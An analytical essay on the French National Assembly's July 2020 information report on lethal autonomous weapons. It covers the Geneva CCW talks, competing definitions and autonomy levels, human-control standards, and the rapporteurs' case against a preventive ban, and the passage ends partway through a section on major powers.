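# The French National Assembly's 2020 report on lethal autonomous weapons: preventive ban or regulation

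## The parliamentary mission and the French position it inherited

Lethal autonomous weapons are, broadly, weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. French officials call them SALA (*systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes*), and campaigners call them killer robots. In July 2020 two members of the French National Assembly, Claude de Ganay and Fabien Gouttefarde, presented their *Rapport d’information sur les systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes* to the Assembly's defence committee. They said they fiercely opposed developing fully autonomous lethal weapons, but they also rejected a preventive ban, a treaty that prohibits a weapon before any army has it in service. They wanted states to negotiate principles of human control within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN arms treaty whose members meet in Geneva. They therefore disagreed with the Campaign to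 Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of organisations seeking a ban treaty, with governments such as Austria's, and with the European Parliament, which had called for a legally binding ban in September 2018.

Very little of this was new in French policy. France had raised lethal autonomous weapons at the CCW in 2013. A year later the political scientist Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer (2014), in *Terminator Ethics*, concluded that regulating them seemed preferable to banning them. By the time of the parliamentary inquiry he directed the strategic research institute of the École militaire in Paris, and the two deputies took their working definition from him. The defence ministry's artificial intelligence strategy of September 2019 had committed France to international law, sufficient human control and human command responsibility, and the deputies restated those commitments in their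 conclusion.

### The mission and its witnesses

Under article 145 of the Assembly's rules, a standing committee can ask a few of its members to study a subject and write an information report, which helps the Assembly keep a check on government policy. Such a report has no legal force, and the government need not act on it. On 22 July 2020 the committee voted unanimously to allow publication of this report, but the vote did not commit anyone to its conclusions. The cover carries that date, while the official file, the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport d’information* (2020), gives 23 July as the filing date and 28 July as the date of online publication.

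De Ganay and Gouttefarde were the mission's rapporteurs, the members who lead the inquiry and write the report. The other nine members were André Chassaigne, Yannick Favennec-Bécot, Jean-Jacques Ferrara, Séverine Gipson, Bastien Lachaud, Philippe Michel-Kleisbauer, Joaquim Pueyo, Joachim Son-Forget and Stéphane Trompille. Lachaud, of the left-wing party France insoumise, set out his disagreements in an annex.

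The committee created the mission in November 2019 and limited it to autonomous weapons rather than military artificial intelligence in general. According to the minutes of the July meeting (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 72*, 2020), some witnesses asked the rapporteurs why they were studying a weapon that did not exist and perhaps never would. Others told them it would be the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and the atomic bomb.

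The rapporteurs worked for nearly seven months and reported holding about thirty hearings. Their annex lists twenty-four hearings and six written contributions. In January 2020 they went to Brussels, where they met staff of Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief, and in early March they went to Washington. The Covid lockdown prevented a planned trip to Geneva, so they heard the French disarmament ambassador, Yann Hwang, and lawyers from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) by video.

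The list of witnesses leans towards the French state. Nearly half of the hearings were with officers and officials, and three more were with the trade associations of the aerospace, land and naval arms industries. Roboticists, lawyers and the Red Cross made up most of the rest. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots sent a written contribution through Human Rights Watch France, and the rapporteurs met its international coordinator, Mary Wareham, in Washington. But they heard no diplomat from Austria, Brazil, China or Russia. Except for the United States, the report relies mostly on French officials and experts for its account of foreign governments.

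### The convention in Geneva

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires those who fight, among other things, to distinguish civilians from combatants, to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military gain, and to avoid causing needless suffering. The International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that these rules apply to all weapons, past, present and future. Under article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must also determine whether international law would forbid its use. In 2020 no treaty rule dealt specifically with autonomous weapons.

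States were discussing whether to write rules on autonomous weapons within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They had adopted the convention on 10 October 1980 to prohibit or restrict weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The convention itself contains only general provisions. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, a guide by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, explains that the prohibitions are in annexed protocols and that states can negotiate more of them. There are five protocols, on non-detectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and the explosive remnants of war. In *Les systèmes d’armes létaux autonomes (SALA)* (2016), the jurist Julien Ancelin, whom the mission later heard, thought that autonomous weapons could get their own protocol in the same way.

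The parties take decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol or a mandate to negotiate it. Outside organisations may attend and speak but cannot take part in decisions. French diplomats liked the forum because the United States, Russia and China all belong to it. Bénédicte Jeannerod, who directed Human Rights Watch in France, told the rapporteurs that the tradition of consensus made a strong protocol unlikely.

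The rapporteurs' account of the convention contains several mistakes. They count 121 parties and list Afghanistan among five signatories that had not ratified, but UN Geneva had welcomed Afghanistan as the 125th party in *Afghanistan joins Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017). By March 2025, UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 128 parties, with Egypt, Nigeria, Sudan and Viet Nam as signatories that had still not ratified. The rapporteurs date the convention's entry into force to 2 December 1981, but the treaty table in *Afghanistan*, from the UN's regional disarmament centre for Asia and the Pacific (UNRCPD), gives 2 December 1983. They also treat the annual meeting of the parties and the review conference as one event, although UNODA describes the review as five-yearly. These mistakes do little harm to the argument, except that the rapporteurs reuse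 the figure of 121 in a claim about how much support the French approach had won.

### France at the talks, 2013 to 2019

In November 2013 the parties accepted a French proposal for an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. The French ambassador Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel chaired the meeting in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, and about 400 experts attended. Jeangène Vilmer counted 24 national delegations that spoke. A German ambassador chaired the next meeting, in April 2015. According to a Carnegie Council account of these early talks, France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom said they had no plans ever to acquire fully autonomous weapons, and only Israel and the United States explicitly kept the option open.

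At the third meeting, in April 2016, France submitted three working papers. In one, it surveyed the technology and concluded that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist, and that information processing was not yet advanced enough to move from machines that assist a human decision to machines that choose targets and open fire. In another, it proposed characteristics for identifying such weapons, the main one being the total absence of human supervision. In the legal paper, it argued that existing humanitarian law applied, and said it would consider developing or using these weapons only if they proved to comply perfectly with international law. This condition was demanding, but weaker than a refusal. Four years later, the rapporteurs wrote that France would not authorise a machine to set or change its own mission.

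The talks became formal in December 2016, when the review conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) (United Nations, *Final report*, 2017). The rapporteurs noted that some observers saw this as a major advance, because Russia and the United States had until then refused to discuss the subject formally. Delegations from 86 countries attended the first session in November 2017, according to *Nations debate autonomous weapons systems* (Teicher, 2025). At that session, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) said that Germany and France had led the informal phase.

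France and Germany brought a joint paper to the group. They asked it to adopt a working definition, a political declaration, and measures to make states more open with one another about their weapons. They suggested that a politically but not legally binding code of conduct could follow, along with an advisory committee of technical experts. PAX's *Crunch Time* (2019) recounts that in August 2018 the two countries again backed a political declaration, while Austria, Brazil and Chile made a rival proposal to negotiate a treaty guaranteeing meaningful human control.

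On 26 September 2019, France and Germany took their version to New York, where foreign ministers from dozens of countries endorsed a declaration on autonomous weapons through the Alliance for Multilateralism. The declaration had eleven guiding principles attached, which the GGE had affirmed the month before. Human Rights Watch responded the same day in *Killer robots ban treaty only credible solution* (2019) that governments serious about the problem should start negotiating a ban.

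### The eleven guiding principles

The principles first state that international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons systems, including autonomous ones. Humans must remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, since accountability cannot pass to a machine, and they must operate any new weapon within a responsible chain of command. Human-machine interaction should ensure that the weapon is used lawfully, and its extent and form depend on the operational context and the weapon's capabilities. States must review the legality of new weapons. They should assess risks during design and testing, consider the dangers of hacking, terrorist acquisition and proliferation, and consider how the technology might help them uphold the law.

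Three of the eleven principles concern the debate itself: policymakers should not attribute human qualities to the technology, their measures should not hamper its peaceful uses, and the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject. When a colleague asked him about the principles in committee, Gouttefarde said that they prohibited the development of humanoid weapons. They contain no such prohibition, and he was misremembering the advice against anthropomorphism.

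The guiding principles are not legally binding. The GGE affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and much of the text only sets out what states should consider. It contains no definition of the weapons, no minimum level of human control and no procedure for checking compliance. The British organisation Article 36, in its *Critical Commentary on the “Guiding Principles”* (2019), pointed out that all but one of the principles dated from 2018 and that they were meant to guide further work, not to be an end in themselves. It found the principle on human-machine interaction useful, but only as a placeholder. It also thought France and Germany could say they had delivered their promised political declaration by relabelling the same text. The ICRC was more favourable and called the principles a good start, though its lawyer Kathleen Lawand regretted that they set no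 norms limiting autonomous weapons in practice.

Hwang considered the principles a real success for French diplomacy that the press had largely ignored, and a possible basis for a future international instrument. The rapporteurs wrote that all 121 parties had endorsed them by consensus at the annual meeting of 13 to 15 November 2019. *Report on Activities*, the Campaign's account of the meeting (Wareham and Kantack, 2020), lists only 83 parties as attending. Consensus there meant that nobody present objected. The Arms Control Association reported that the same states could not agree to begin formal work on a legal instrument. They told the GGE to spend 2020 and 2021 on "aspects of the normative and operational framework", a phrase loose enough for both advocates and opponents of a treaty to accept.

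### Governments and campaigners

De Ganay and Gouttefarde sorted governments by how much regulation they wanted. About twenty states, many of them Latin American, wanted an immediate, binding treaty to ban the weapons preventively. The rapporteurs named Austria, Mexico and Venezuela among them, and remarked that this camp included countries without the technology or industry to build such weapons. The United States and some of its close partners conceded that autonomy might raise humanitarian problems but refused to constrain themselves with any instrument. France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom took a middle position, offering a political commitment and wanting the CCW to produce norms, or at least principles.

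The Campaign's tally from October 2019 differs from the rapporteurs' scheme. Wareham and Kantack counted thirty states in favour of a ban, among them Brazil, Egypt and Pakistan. They listed France and the United Kingdom, along with the United States, Russia and Israel, as opposed to negotiating new international law. The two accounts are compatible because they address different questions. France opposed negotiating a treaty, as the United States and Russia did, but it was open to some common commitment, while the Campaign reported that those two states opposed political measures as well as legal ones. There was therefore a middle position, though it was narrower than the rapporteurs' scheme suggests. It may not have been uniform either, because Germany and Japan are absent from the Campaign's list of opponents.

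China and Russia did not fit the scheme well. China proposed to ban the use of autonomous weapons but not the research leading to them, and insisted on agreeing a definition before talks went further. Jeangène Vilmer advised the rapporteurs to treat this position with caution, since China had never said it would refrain from designing or producing such weapons. The Campaign counted China among its thirty states, but added a similar reservation in a footnote. The rapporteurs thought Russia was being obstructive, because it had called autonomous weapons a non-subject and had tried several times to cut the number of days for discussing them. The GGE met for ten days in 2018 and seven in 2019. Jeangène Vilmer warned that such behaviour strengthened other states' wish to take the debate out of the CCW.

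According to the rapporteurs, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots brought together 160 organisations in 66 countries. Its French members were Handicap International, the Observatoire des armements, Sciences Citoyennes and Human Rights Watch, whose Paris office coordinated the group. Amnesty International belonged to the international coalition but not formally to the French one. In 2018 and early 2019, the French members published a note on why France should oppose killer robots, held a press conference and a round table, and met French officials.

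The rapporteurs described the Campaign's case at some length, but several of their witnesses had little patience with it. Claire Legras, the defence ministry's head of legal affairs, called the debate "très hystérisé" (worked up into hysteria). The rapporteurs also wrote that several people they had met suggested that Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft were funding campaigns for a ban to distract the public from their own contested products. They did not name these people or offer evidence for the claim.

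## What the report counted as an autonomous weapon, and the human control it required

Some witnesses told De Ganay and Gouttefarde that lethal autonomous weapons already existed, but the two concluded that such weapons might appear only in the medium term. They blamed most of the disagreement on people confusing automation, by which they meant action programmed in advance, with autonomy. But their report contains three definitions of an autonomous weapon, which cover different sets of weapons.

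### Six levels of automation

Thierry Berthier, a researcher at the Saint-Cyr military academy's research centre (CREC), gave the rapporteurs a scale from L0 to L5 that he had published in 2019.

| Level | Who picks the target | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|---|
| L0: remotely operated | The operator | The operator, from a distance |
| L1: copies the operator | The operator, through a sight connected to the weapon's | The operator; the weapon fires only when the operator does, at the same target |
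| L2: semi-autonomous in movement and detection | The machine suggests objects and the operator chooses among them | A human supervisor |
| L3: autonomous, but needs authorisation | The machine proposes a target | A human supervisor |
| L4: autonomous under supervision | The machine | The machine, but a supervisor can switch it off and take back control |
| L5: autonomous without supervision | The machine | The machine, and people can stop it only by destroying it |

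Russia's Marker robot, which the rapporteurs believed Russian forces had tested in Syria, works much like L1, in that the robot shoots at the same target as the soldier. At L2 the operator still supplies a route and indicates targets. An L3 machine finds its own way and recognises objects, so the human only has to approve or refuse. At L4 the machine makes the decision to fire. An L5 weapon finds and attacks targets in the same way as an L4 weapon, but the human can no longer switch it off.

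According to Berthier, all military powers and even some non-state groups had broadly mastered the lower levels, while the higher ones existed only in research demonstrators. The rapporteurs reserved the term SALA for L5. For L2 to L4 they adopted the term "semi-autonomous lethal weapons" (SALSA) from Gérard de Boisboissel, an engineer at the same centre, because they found it more precise than the usual division into humans "in", "on" and "out of" the decision loop. Several officers wanted to go further and grade each function of a weapon separately, from navigation to the decision to fire. Theatrum Belli's *Dissuader demain de l'emploi d'armes nouvelles* describes the armed forces' joint concept of July 2018 as dividing automated systems into supervised, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous ones. The concept's drafters also advised against the phrase "autonomous system", which they thought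 confusing.

Berthier's scale is weak at the top levels because it records whether an off switch exists, but not whether anyone has time to use it. De Boisboissel told the rapporteurs that a person reacts in seconds and a machine in milliseconds. When the crew of a French warship puts the SENIT combat system's missile defence in automatic mode, it responds in a fraction of a second. A supervisor may therefore have little more influence over a particular shot at L4 than at L5.

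### Three definitions

De Ganay and Gouttefarde first adopted Jeangène Vilmer's definition, which they described as commonly accepted internationally: a weapon system able to choose and engage a target without human intervention in a changing environment. They later wrote that only L5 corresponded to a lethal autonomous weapon system (SALA, in its French acronym). The report's draft resolution is narrower still. It describes weapons that could set their own objectives, or change them during a mission, without human validation, and that would not be subject to human supervision or a chain of command.

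Suppose an army sends an armed robot to patrol a valley. The robot finds its own route, identifies a vehicle as hostile and fires, while a supervisor watches on a screen and could switch it off. This is an L4 weapon rather than an L5 one because the supervisor could have stopped it. It chose and engaged a target alone in changing surroundings, so it meets Jeangène Vilmer's definition, at least if "without human intervention" means that nobody intervened in the attack. It falls outside the resolution's definition because officers gave it its mission and a supervisor remained in charge. If the radio link then fails permanently, the robot becomes an L5 weapon, but it still has not set its own mission.

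The rapporteurs did not seem to notice the difference. In committee, de Ganay defined a SALA as a weapon that chooses and engages a target alone in a changing environment, and that humans can bring back under control only by destroying it. He presented these as one idea, but the second condition excludes the patrolling robot, which the first includes.

The requirement that a weapon set its own mission comes from the Greek roots of the word "autonomy", *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). Gouttefarde told the committee that a SALA meeting France's "pure and perfect" definition did not exist and had little chance of ever existing, if only because it might turn on its makers. France's other criterion, lethality, excludes robots that incapacitate people without killing them, such as the SNIBOT, whose software keeps it from aiming at vital parts of the body.

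Others defined autonomous weapons differently. Ancelin started from the definition proposed in 2013 by Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, which covers robotic weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by a human operator. A weapon can meet this definition even if a person switches it on and can switch it off. The definition includes both L4 and L5.

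The rapporteurs contrasted their definition with a much looser one, which they attributed to most campaigning organisations. It would cover every armed robot, including the remotely piloted drones that France flew in the Sahel. They quoted nothing from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots that goes this far, and the passage they did quote from its contribution refers to "entirely autonomous" weapons. A study for the French army's foresight observatory also used the term more broadly than the rapporteurs did. In it, the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique (2020) wrote that the United States, China, Russia and Israel were preparing to deploy SALA under supervision, but a supervised weapon is not a SALA under the rapporteurs' definition.

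In his annex, Bastien Lachaud objected that a definition limited to weapons with the human out of the loop should not make people neglect the grave misuses possible with the broader group. In 2021, the defence ministry's ethics committee (Comité d’éthique de la défense) put weapons with some autonomy under human command in a separate category, SALIA, in its *Avis sur l’intégration de l’autonomie des systèmes d’armes létaux*.

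### The turret, the interceptor and the missile

The SGR-A1 is a gun turret that Samsung developed and South Korea installed on its border with the North. It detects targets automatically and can fire without human intervention. De Ganay and Gouttefarde nevertheless did not count it as an autonomous weapon, because it fires only under conditions that programmers set beforehand and because it cannot move. They wrote that mobility was one of the tacitly recognised criteria.

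Neither reason is very satisfactory. Mobility appears in none of their three definitions, and a fixed gun can still face changing surroundings as people, animals and vehicles come into view. The objection about programming is too broad if it applies to every machine that follows rules it cannot escape. Éric Trappier, who headed the aerospace industry association, told the mission that any decision a machine makes results from human programming, and by that standard no weapon would ever count as a SALA. The rapporteurs could have drawn a better distinction, because they expected a real SALA to use machine learning to cope with situations its programmers had not foreseen. The SGR-A1, as they described it, does not do this. But they also wrote that existing systems had at most some autonomous functions, never including firing, and on the next page they described a turret that can fire by itself.

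Under Heyns's definition, the SGR-A1 would count as an autonomous weapon whenever its operators left it in automatic mode, because it would then select and attack targets without further human intervention. On Berthier's scale, its firing function would be at L4 if a guard could switch it off.

Iron Dome, the Israeli system that intercepts short-range rockets and shells, is a harder case for supporters of a broad definition. The rapporteurs excluded it because it responds automatically to one known type of threat and cannot adapt if its environment changes. They said the same of Phalanx, the US Navy's gun for shooting down incoming missiles. Heyns's wording would probably cover both when they fire without an operator's approval, although most people would not think of a rocket interceptor as a killer robot. A broad definition therefore needs another test to exclude these defences, such as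 whether the weapon attacks people or objects. The rapporteurs could have used this test too, but they relied on the limits of the programming. Those limits are not always clear. SENIT, which they also called automated, reassigns weapons and targets as the threat develops and continually recalculates its firing sequence.

The SCALP cruise missile comes up in the debate mainly because its name includes the word "autonomous": *système de croisière conventionnel autonome à longue portée* (long-range autonomous conventional cruise system). French and British aircraft carry it, and it flies about 400 kilometres to a target that people have chosen and programmed in advance. If it cannot reach the target, it can crash in an area also chosen in advance. The rapporteurs were right to exclude it, and Heyns's definition would exclude it too, because the missile does not select what it attacks. Only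 the very loose definition that the rapporteurs attributed to campaigners would include it.

### Weapons already in use

The claim that autonomous weapons "do not exist" is much easier to defend for these three examples than for some others, such as the Spice 250, an Israeli glide bomb that Gouttefarde described in committee. It has a range of 100 kilometres, and he said it had already been used in Syria. The bomb compares its sensor data with three-dimensional models of about 300 targets in its memory. If it loses its main target, it can head for a secondary one by itself. Gouttefarde had asked witnesses whether this was artificial intelligence, and they disagreed.

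The bomb comes close to meeting Jeangène Vilmer's definition, since it recognises a target and can switch to another without human input. It arguably also changes its objective during the mission, as the resolution's definition requires. One can reply that people approved every target when they loaded the list. This seems right, but it makes the classification depend on how specific the list is, because approving one particular bridge is very different from approving anything that looks like a tank.

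Loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack, are a stronger counter-example. The Ministère des Armées' reading list, *Biblioveille sala*, summarises a book by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped write American policy on autonomous weapons. Scharre counted at least 30 countries with supervised weapon systems, which they used against objects rather than people. He classed loitering munitions separately, with mines that release a torpedo and certain air-dropped anti-tank weapons, and called these "fully autonomous weapons" because they can choose their targets. The rapporteurs also knew of a survey by Vincent Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, that listed existing weapons he considered autonomous. They set it aside because, they said, specialists almost unanimously regarded existing systems as merely programmed.

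A loitering munition that searches for moving vehicles can select and engage a target on its own in a changing environment, so on an ordinary reading it meets Jeangène Vilmer's definition. If its operators cannot recall it after launch, it also has the feature that separates L5 from L4. But it does not meet the resolution's definition, because someone decided where to send it and what it should look for.

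All these weapons were in use or on show by 2020. If some of them met Jeangène Vilmer's definition then, they still meet it in 2026, so no later development can make the rapporteurs' claim true on that definition. On the resolution's definition, the claim was sound when they made it. It would become false only if an army fielded a weapon that gives itself missions. Better target recognition or longer flights without a radio link would not be enough. These older examples cannot show whether any army has fielded such a weapon since.

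### The control a commander must keep

De Ganay and Gouttefarde held that a commander must be able to take back control of a machine at any time, to give it new orders, cancel old ones or change its rules. The commander may delegate part of a mission to the machine, but never the decision to fire. If the machine made that decision, nobody would weigh the threat against the rules of engagement and the wider tactical situation. At most, a commander could put an armed robot into a semi-automatic firing mode.

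The rapporteurs thought that armies everywhere would want human control. Defence ministry officials told them that no state could accept a weapon escaping its control, and the roboticist Raja Chatila said it would insult soldiers to suppose that lethal autonomous weapons could replace them. The specialists could imagine only two uses for a fully autonomous weapon. Terrorists might release one, or a retreating army might leave some behind to slow its enemy, as it would a minefield. Armies have laid a great many minefields, so the second use is a reason for some concern.

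An L4 weapon meets only one of the rapporteurs' two requirements, because its supervisor can take back control but the machine decides to fire. Read literally, their standard forbids such a weapon, even though they did not count it as a SALA. They were more permissive in committee. De Ganay considered semi-autonomous weapons, a category that includes L4, particularly useful against drone swarms and very fast missiles. Gouttefarde said that keeping a human in the loop against such missiles would risk annihilation. He thought autonomy much easier to accept in the air or deep under water than on land, where civilians live. De Boisboissel expected weapons with supervised autonomy over firing to appear within decades, whatever anyone wished. The rapporteurs never settled whether France should accept the kind of autonomous weapon that their witnesses thought most likely.

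The three principles of the defence ministry's 2019 strategy, which overlap with the eleven agreed in Geneva, also leave open how much human control is enough. They require respect for existing law and enough interaction between human and machine to supervise and control every weapon. To preserve command responsibility, only human commanders may define and validate the rules by which a weapon operates and engages targets. The strategy refers to a "sufficient" level of human control, but the rapporteurs did not specify what that level is.

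Ancelin had distinguished three standards of human control in the Geneva debates, and the choice between them could affect which weapons were allowed. "Effective" control would exclude any weapon that can use lethal force without a prior human check. "Significant" control (usually "meaningful" in English) might be satisfied by general supervision of what the weapon does. "Appropriate human judgement" requires only that people use the weapon as they had planned, so it could allow a machine for which humans had only written rules of engagement in advance. The rapporteurs refused to delegate firing, which resembles effective control, but they also insisted that humans be able to take back command, which is closer to significant control.

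### Legal review under article 36

France has one procedure that could apply these principles to actual weapons, the legal review required by article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The defence ministry issued a new instruction on these reviews in 2019. According to the report, the procurement agency and the armed forces staff examine a planned weapon before France commits any money, to check whether any of its functions could breach humanitarian law or a specific treaty prohibition. They keep a file on the weapon throughout its development and can review it again if the law or the facts change.

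Claire Legras, the ministry's legal director, said that a purely autonomous system "would not even pass the first stage". If she is right, French law already bars France from having L5 weapons. But she was predicting the outcome for a weapon that nobody had submitted, and her assurance does not cover L4. According to the written report, her department examines a weapon only when there is serious doubt, although Gouttefarde told the committee that it did so at each stage.

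Caroline Brandao of the French Red Cross considered article 36 the main obstacle to applying humanitarian law to autonomous weapons. The article does not specify how a state should carry out the review, and governments keep the results confidential. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether two states asked the same questions about similar weapons, or whether a state carried out a review at all.

### Why a human should decide

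Most of the reasons the rapporteurs gave for human control count against L4 weapons almost as much as against L5. They began with judgement, quoting the philosopher Dominique Lambert's *Ethique et autonomie* (2019). Lambert argued that a machine cannot judge, because judging sometimes means declining to apply a rule, or even breaking it, to preserve its spirit. Colonel Loïc Rullière of the air force staff also thought it a mistake to base a lethal strike on mathematical rules.

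This argument has some force under humanitarian law, because no formula can weigh expected civilian harm against military gain. Ancelin added that a soldier can change his mind when the person in front of him changes behaviour, whereas a machine moves almost at once from recognising a target to applying a rule. He doubted that machines could respect the law in urban fighting with poor visibility unless humans were effectively involved. But the argument is weaker against systems that learn from examples than against those that follow written rules, and the rapporteurs expected SALA to learn from examples. They also admitted that human fighters often fail to distinguish civilians from combatants, and Brandao told them that new technology might improve respect for the law.

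Heyns argued that people killed by an algorithm are treated as mere targets and cannot appeal to the humanity of whoever is on the other side. This objection would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon.

People also often cannot reconstruct why a learning system produced a given result. The rapporteurs cited the Go program AlphaGo, which they said had beaten the world champion with seventeen moves that its programmers could not explain. A commander who cannot tell why a weapon acts as it does cannot be sure that it will behave consistently, and unrepresentative training data may have given it an ethnic bias that nobody has noticed. Emmanuel Chiva, who directed the defence innovation agency, thought a complete explanation would remain impossible. The procurement agency had therefore helped to write a guide that sets an acceptable level of risk for using artificial intelligence in particular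 functions. CREC's *Armes autonomes et combats a haute intensite* (2022) warned that many machines interacting without direct human supervision could develop collective behaviour that nobody had predicted and that harmed the attacker as well as the enemy.

If such a weapon killed civilians unlawfully, prosecutors would have trouble finding a guilty person. Criminal liability generally requires a criminal act and an intention to commit it, and a machine has no intentions. Under Additional Protocol I, commanders can be held responsible for their subordinates' crimes only if they had information from which they could conclude that a crime was coming. The rapporteurs inferred that a SALA would have to announce its intentions to someone before a commander could be held responsible. The lawyer Alain Bensoussan proposed giving robots legal personality. Lambert replied that responsibility means being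 able to answer for one's acts, which a robot cannot do.

The difficulty is real but narrower than the rapporteurs made it sound. A state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, and victims might sue a manufacturer over a defective product. An officer who launches a weapon knowing that it cannot tell civilians from soldiers could also face a charge for the launch itself. The difficulty remains when the officer had good reason to trust the weapon and it then did something nobody had foreseen. Ancelin pointed out that the machine's records, unless someone had tampered with them, might make the facts easier to establish than after an ordinary attack. But in such a case, even a complete record would not show that anyone had intended the deaths.

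## Why the rapporteurs rejected a preventive ban, and how its advocates answered

De Ganay and Gouttefarde opposed a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, although France should lose little by signing one if armies have no use for such weapons and French legal review would reject them anyway. They thought it futile to ban weapons that did not exist, and feared that loose wording would cover existing defences and research on military artificial intelligence. They also expected the major powers to stay out and terrorists to ignore the rules, so that only Europe would fall behind.

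### Banning a weapon before it exists

The rapporteurs wrote in their introduction that a preventive ban would be "vaine" (futile) because SALA did not exist. As stated, this argument is weak. States can agree not to do something that nobody has done yet, as they did in 1967 when they banned nuclear weapons in orbit. The rapporteurs also wanted states to negotiate a framework for SALA, which would be pointless too if a ban were pointless because the weapons did not exist.

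The rapporteurs opened the report with a remark by Louis Gautier, a former secretary-general for defence and national security. He said that nobody would neutralise the military uses of AI, just as nobody had disinvented the atomic bomb or the crossbow bolt, which a church council banned in 1139. The crossbow comparison fits lethal autonomous weapons less well, because soldiers wanted crossbows and, according to the rapporteurs, did not want these weapons.

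Campaigners had a better precedent in the CCW's fourth protocol, on blinding lasers, which states adopted in October 1995 and which entered into force in July 1998. In *Pourquoi la France doit s'opposer au développement des robots tueurs* (2018), the Campagne contre les robots tueurs, made up of the French members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, cited this protocol and said that no army had ever used such a laser on a battlefield. It also argued that an early ban is cheaper, because states have no stocks to destroy and arms companies know the rules before they invest, and that waiting for the first victims is immoral.

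The protocol on blinding lasers shows that a ban on a future weapon need not be futile, but it is a less exact model for autonomous weapons. Its negotiators knew what they were prohibiting, because in 1995 a Chinese manufacturer was already offering a blinding laser for sale. They could also define the weapon by the injury it was designed to cause, permanent blindness, whereas an autonomous weapon may do the same damage as one that a soldier fires. The protocol bans the use and transfer of blinding lasers but not their development, and it does not cover accidental blinding by lasers that armies use for other purposes. The United States, Russia and China all eventually joined. The precedent therefore supports the Campaign's argument for acting early and the French government's preference for negotiating within the CCW, where the parties reached this ban by consensus.

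In their draft resolution, the rapporteurs made the point more carefully, arguing that a preventive ban would not deal with the legal and ethical problems of increasingly autonomous weapons. This is a fair objection to a ban on L5 weapons alone, the unsupervised machines at the top of Berthier's scale, because such a ban would leave out the supervised weapons that witnesses expected. But it is a reason to broaden the rules, and the rapporteurs went on to object to rules they considered too broad.

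### What else a ban might catch

Jeangène Vilmer told the mission that the Geneva talks had become a "semantic war", in which some participants kept their terms ambiguous on purpose. Emmanuel Bresson, who advised the defence ministry on AI, warned that a broad reading of "lethal" and "autonomous" could outlaw systems France already relied on for part of its defence. Switzerland, Egypt and Ireland had proposed dropping lethality from the definition. The rapporteurs took this as an attempt to move the debate to a forum more favourable to a ban.

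The Campaign replied that states always argue about definitions and settle them during negotiations, as they had for chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions. The political declaration that France preferred would also need agreed terms. The mission's own witnesses gave the Campaign some support on this point. The ICRC did not think the lack of a definition justified delay, and the French diplomat David Bertolotti said that negotiators without one usually approach the subject another way. France was already doing so by concentrating on the interaction between human and machine.

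Bresson's worry was still reasonable. The Campaign wanted states to prohibit weapons with autonomy in the "essential functions" of choosing and attacking a target. Its examples of growing autonomy included Phalanx and two French defences that can react by themselves once switched on, the SAMP/T anti-missile system and the Galix system for protecting armoured vehicles. The Campaign treated these systems as steps towards killer robots and did not say whether a treaty should allow them.

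The rapporteurs' larger concern was that a ban would hold back research. The Campaign answered that no weapons ban had ever held back civilian research or other military uses of a technology. Laser research had continued after the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, it argued, and the chemical industry had continued after the ban on chemical weapons. It also quoted an open letter against autonomous weapons signed by nearly 4,000 AI and robotics researchers, who had no obvious interest in harming their own field. The comparisons with lasers and chemicals are only partly helpful, because a laser rangefinder and a blinding laser are different devices, while the same software can find a tank for a human gunner or for an autonomous weapon. A workable ban would have to govern how armies set up and use the software, because nobody could separate permitted from prohibited software at the research stage.

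The rapporteurs examined a European Parliament resolution of 12 September 2018, which passed with 82 per cent of the vote and was the Parliament's third since 2014 in favour of a ban. In it, members asked EU governments to work for negotiations on a legally binding prohibition and to adopt a common position guaranteeing real human control over the critical functions of weapons. They also wanted to prevent the development and production of any weapon that chose and attacked targets without such control.

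De Ganay and Gouttefarde agreed with most of this. They wanted a common position because it would give Europe more weight in Geneva, and they said the demand for human control matched their own view perfectly. They had reservations about the ban because they feared it would cut off money for programmes that might contribute to an autonomous weapon but also had other purposes.

The draft rules of the European Defence Fund suggest that lawyers could deal with this problem. Under article 11, the Fund should not support the development of lethal autonomous weapons that allow no meaningful human control over decisions to select and engage human beings, with an exception for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. The rapporteurs accepted this wording, provided that nobody used it to exclude research on autonomy in general, and Gouttefarde told the committee to remain vigilant.

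The rapporteurs conceded a lot by accepting that the clause left research alone, because it was broader than the prohibition they thought dangerous. Unlike the definition in their own resolution, it would exclude from funding a robot that hunted people without meaningful control even if officers had given it its mission. A funding rule is admittedly easier to live with than a treaty, since it applies only to projects submitted for European funding and officials can settle doubtful cases one by one. The draft also made funding depend on how international law developed, so a badly worded treaty would have affected the Fund's grants too. That gave France a good reason to care about the wording, which it could influence only by taking part in the negotiation.

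### States that would stay outside

The argument about the major powers predated the mission. In December 2018, two deputies from the governing majority had made the case for a ban to ministers. Lagleize, in *Interdiction des systèmes d'armes létales autonomes (robots tueurs)*, put the Campaign's three demands to the foreign minister almost word for word. Toutut-Picard (2018), in *Systèmes d'armes létales autonomes*, asked the armed forces minister whether France would support a binding treaty, as it had on landmines and cluster munitions.

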